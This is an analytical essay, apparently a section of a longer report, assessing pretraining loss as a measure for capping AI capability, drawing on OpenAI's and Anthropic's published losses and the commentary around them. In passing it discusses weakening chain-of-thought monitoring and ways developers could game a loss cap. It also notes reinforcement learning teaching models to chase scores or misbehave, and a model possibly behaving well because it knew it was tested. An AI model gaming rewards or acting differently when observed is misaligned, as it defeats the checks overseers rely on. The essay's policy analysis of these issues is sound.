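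If the tasks lose 30% of the valid signal, the simulation 20% and the scoring 25%, the total is at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban recommends against basing important decisions on a benchmark with a total of 0.50 or less unless other evidence supports it. This standard is demanding, since a benchmark that keeps 79% of the valid signal at every stage would not meet it.

The calculation assumes that the stages fail independently. On the simplest reading, each number is the share of tasks that a stage handles properly. If failures are independent, 42% of tasks get through all three stages. But if the same tasks cause trouble at every stage, as many as 70% could get through, and if the failures never overlap, only 25% would, so 0.42 is not an upper limit on this reading. Caban does consider one kind of dependence. When models from the same company write the tasks, play the user and judge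 the result, they may share biases that make the estimate too optimistic.

Errors can also cancel out. If simulated users make an agent look 5 points better and a strict scorer makes it look 5 points worse, the average score is correct even though both stages are faulty. The size of the error at each stage therefore doesn't determine the total error. Nobody should rely on errors cancelling, though, because the same faults may affect the next agent differently.

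The three numbers also measure different things. V₁ measures how closely the benchmark's tasks match an ideal set, V₂ the agreement between results with simulated and real users, and V₃ the agreement between scorers. No theory shows that their product represents a proportion of anything. Caban accepts this, calling the formula a "conceptual bound" and a heuristic rather than a proved theorem.

Caban examined five benchmark configurations and couldn't calculate a total for any of them. Three of the four benchmarks behind them use a fixed program as the scorer, which leaves V₃ undefined. For the fourth, nobody had published the necessary comparison with human scorers. Some of the other inputs also don't match. For τ-bench, V₁ comes from the airline tasks and V₂ from the retail tasks, so their product would describe neither set.

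The formula is more useful for deciding what to repair than for grading a benchmark. With stages at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, raising the weakest by 0.10 brings the product to 0.48, while raising the strongest by 0.10 brings it to 0.47. The difference grows when one stage is much worse than the others. If scoring were at 0.30 instead of 0.75, the product would be 0.17. Perfect tasks would raise it only to 0.24, while perfect scoring would raise it to 0.56.

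## A proposed measure judged on all four criteria: pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed pretraining loss as a measure that could serve as a basis for limits on AI capability. Language models are trained in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is how badly the model predicts new text at the end of this stage. The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward the outputs that score well.

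Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay the company published on 22 November. He disclosed the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, although this helps competitors, and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the main passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

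One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In September, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) explained that this monitoring is becoming less dependable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

### From probabilities to a loss

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a loss. Take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all N tokens:

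$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3, or about 1.03. Its perplexity is about 2.8, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when it is calculated with base-2 logarithms. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.69 if it is in nats but 1.99 if it is in bits. The table converts losses to perplexities assuming nats, because Raschka's account of OpenAI's chart implies them and they are usual in machine learning. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and the rest from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*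 (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The test text is OpenAI's internal code, which the company keeps out of its training data. OpenAI's researchers have trusted this test for years. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among them, records the joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

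In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Starting from a loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent pace, or about a year and a half at the older one.

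### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

To predict the last line of a computer function, a model has to work out what the function does, and following a proof helps it predict the next step. Pachocki therefore sees pretraining as the main source of a model's intelligence and most other methods as ways of using that intelligence. Loss may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has a test for yet.

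OpenAI's record offers some support, since its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. But people could tell what a loss of 0.76 meant only after models had reached it, and the same is true of 0.68. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

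Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's losses too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Its drawback as the basis for a limit is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compares loss with a capability index. The public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses Epoch AI's method of combining many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic has its own version. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. These are Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them:

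| Model | Loss, on its own company's scale | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. They score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their loss is almost the same. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

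*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. That is a serious problem for a limit, which is meant to guarantee that models are no more capable than some level. A developer that keeps its loss above 0.90 has shown that its pretrained model is no better than GPT-4o's at predicting that text, but not how capable the finished model is.

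Anthropic's figures also contain evidence for Pachocki's view. 机器之心 gives the loss and index score of seven Claude models from 2026, four of them released and three internal. As loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225, the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3, and the correlation between the two is about −0.95. The order isn't perfect, because an internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4). The correlation is also presumably due in part to Anthropic improving its later training over the same months. Loss is a good guide to capability while a company improves pretraining and later training together, but a cap on loss would give companies a reason to stop doing so.

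Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two effects, using models whose weights anyone can download. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models, from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fits

$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + ct$$

where L is the loss of the pretrained model, adjusted for its tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), and t is the release date. The coefficient c is then the yearly gain among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

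If this held for the leading companies, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks it might not hold, especially under a cap, when later training and longer reasoning would be the only ways left to improve. A company that could only assign its researchers to those methods might make c larger. The estimate could also overstate real progress, because c includes any gains from tuning models to the benchmarks in the index.

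Loss and capability have also improved at different rates over time. The pace of progress on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. The running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) traces this change to OpenAI, whose loss was barely moving at the time. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but 机器之心 reports that METR found no equal acceleration in the index. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of index points.

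Whether these gaps make loss invalid depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to cap what finished models can do, the o3 example counts heavily against loss. But Pachocki is also worried about models that can solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that the number of tasks models can do this way grows as loss falls. For that danger, a measure that leaves out written reasoning may be better than an index that includes it, because when a model scores highly by reasoning at length in writing, a monitor can at least read that reasoning. But OpenAI's evidence comes from its own models, and developers would need to see the same pattern in other companies' models before choosing a threshold for everyone.

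### Why two companies' losses can't be compared

Loss avoids much of the noise in ordinary benchmarks. The model assigns a probability to every token, so testers don't have to sample replies at random or get a judge to mark them. Running the same model on the same text again should give nearly the same number.

The choice of text still adds some error. Suppose losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the test contains 200,000 independent tokens. The average then has a standard error of about 0.003, which is too large to distinguish GPT-4o from o3 but much smaller than the fall of 0.14 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the true error would be larger. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement,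 which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

Ord has also objected that the test consists of code. Developers now train models on more code than they used to, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on other writing. Ivanov checked this by measuring open-weight models' losses on a mixture of code, a mixture of web pages and a mixture of miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the 52% estimate hardly changed. Losses on single datasets correlated less strongly, however, and OpenAI's test uses a single company's code.

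The tokeniser causes a larger problem. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. One tokeniser cuts the passage into 250 tokens, giving a loss of 0.80 per token, while the other cuts it into 320, giving 0.625. If the limit were a minimum loss of 0.68 per token, only the second model would breach it. Davidmanheim warns that this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its tokeniser uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

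Dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models 0.2 and removes the problem. OpenAI staff replied to Davidmanheim and others that such adjustments are not hard. OpenAI's own series may need the same adjustment, because the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and it is unclear whether the published values account for the change.

Correcting for the tokeniser would not make the two companies' published values comparable, because each company also tests on its own code. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, but this is no evidence that Fable predicts text better, because one company's code may be more repetitive. For now, outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

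### Cheap for developers, closed to outsiders

A developer can calculate loss by running a model once over a fixed text. Nobody has to write tasks, pay experts or wait for agents to finish, and the test doesn't become too easy the way METR's time horizon tasks have. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could stop a project before the stage that might teach the model dangerous behaviour.

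Outsiders can do almost none of this, because they would need both the pretrained model, which companies seldom release, and the private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each company would score itself on text nobody else can see, and that Pachocki's essay on perplexity names no outside verifier. But Pachocki had suggested in September that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards. Kaplan proposes evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and according to 机器之心 both companies have committed to this.

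Embedded evaluators could repeat each company's calculation, but the results would still come from two tests on two private codebases. To put the results on a common scale, someone would have to run every company's pretrained models on the same text. Public text could end up in training data, so a neutral body could write or collect fresh text for each round, keep it secret until the round was over, and run the models on the companies' own machines. The computing would cost little, but getting rival companies to let the same outsiders test unreleased models would be difficult.

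### What a cap would reward

A rule based on a single number is clear. A developer can see how far its model is from a limit of 0.70 and estimate when the model will reach it, and a regulator doesn't need to weigh forty benchmarks against one another.

Loss is also a better trigger than the computing power used to train a model. Laws in California and New York define frontier models using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But according to Kaplan and the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than that to train. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. On that estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach one year takes fewer than 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. Because better training methods usually lower the loss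 as well, a limit on loss would go out of date more slowly.

The rule would also reverse the usual incentive to game a measure. Developers normally want their benchmark scores to look better than they are, but under a cap they would want their loss to look worse. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it can be as capable as any other.

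A milder trick would be to train a model to put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token in every prediction, then ignore that token in use. Every other probability would shrink to nine-tenths of its value, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.68 would score 0.785 and look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, though it would still rank real tokens in the same order. An inspector with access to the model would notice this quickly.

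The changes Kaplan describes are harder to police because developers might have honest reasons to make them. A developer could alter how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective. Either change can raise the loss without weakening the finished model.

Kaplan adds that a developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, since neither customers nor staff use pretraining loss for anything. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but grants that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. Davidmanheim may be right about a measure that developers only report, but Kaplan's argument about incentives is more convincing when the measure decides whether a company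 may continue training. That argument is weaker for models a company uses only internally, since it doesn't have to sell them.

Even honest developers would have a reason to change course. If they could not improve pretraining, they could take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. As evidence, Kaplan gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together, where lower is better:

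| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores suggest that models with stronger pretraining learn good behaviour more readily, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because of the test. The scores also don't show what happens when developers give the same pretrained model more reinforcement learning, which is the main question. An experiment could answer it by training copies of one pretrained model with reinforcement learning for different lengths of time and auditing each copy.

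Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the ECI;
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people.

The capability score would have detected o3, but it is measured after reinforcement learning instead of before, and it has the same faults as the benchmarks it uses. Anthropic's version would be as hard for outsiders to check as OpenAI's code. The tests of evasion come closest to measuring what Pachocki is worried about. AI's effect on research is probably the hardest to verify, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for its October assessment.

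Pachocki's wording allows for "other measurements", so the two proposals are closer than they look in the exchange. They differ mainly over whether loss should be able to halt development or only prompt a closer look. The evidence favours using it only to prompt a closer look. A limit that would have allowed o3 but stopped GPT-4.5 is too unreliable a guide to capability to be binding on its own, but a sudden fall in loss is a good reason to run the slower and more expensive tests early.

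Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any limit on the models a company trains, whatever the measure, because researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force, and capability could jump once it was lifted. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models. A better measure would not resolve this objection, which is about what the limit applies to.

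### Verdicts

| Criterion | Verdict on pretraining loss | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Good for the strength of a pretrained model, promising for reasoning that monitors can't see, poor as an upper bound on a finished model's capability | Results from several companies showing that capability at a fixed loss hardly rises, even with much more reinforcement learning, would improve it. Models elsewhere whose hidden reasoning doesn't grow as loss falls would weaken it. |
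| Reliability | Probably high for one company using one text and one tokeniser; no basis yet for comparing companies | Every company's pretrained models, scored per character on the same fresh texts, would show whether the ranking depends on the text. |
| Feasibility | Cheap and early for developers, out of reach for outsiders | A trusted outside body that regularly ran unreleased models on secret text would remove most of the obstacle. |
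| Usability | Clear as an early warning, unsafe as the only limit | A trial in which skilled developers tried to raise a model's loss without harming the finished model, and failed, would strengthen the case for a cap. So would proof that extra reinforcement learning doesn't make models less safe. |
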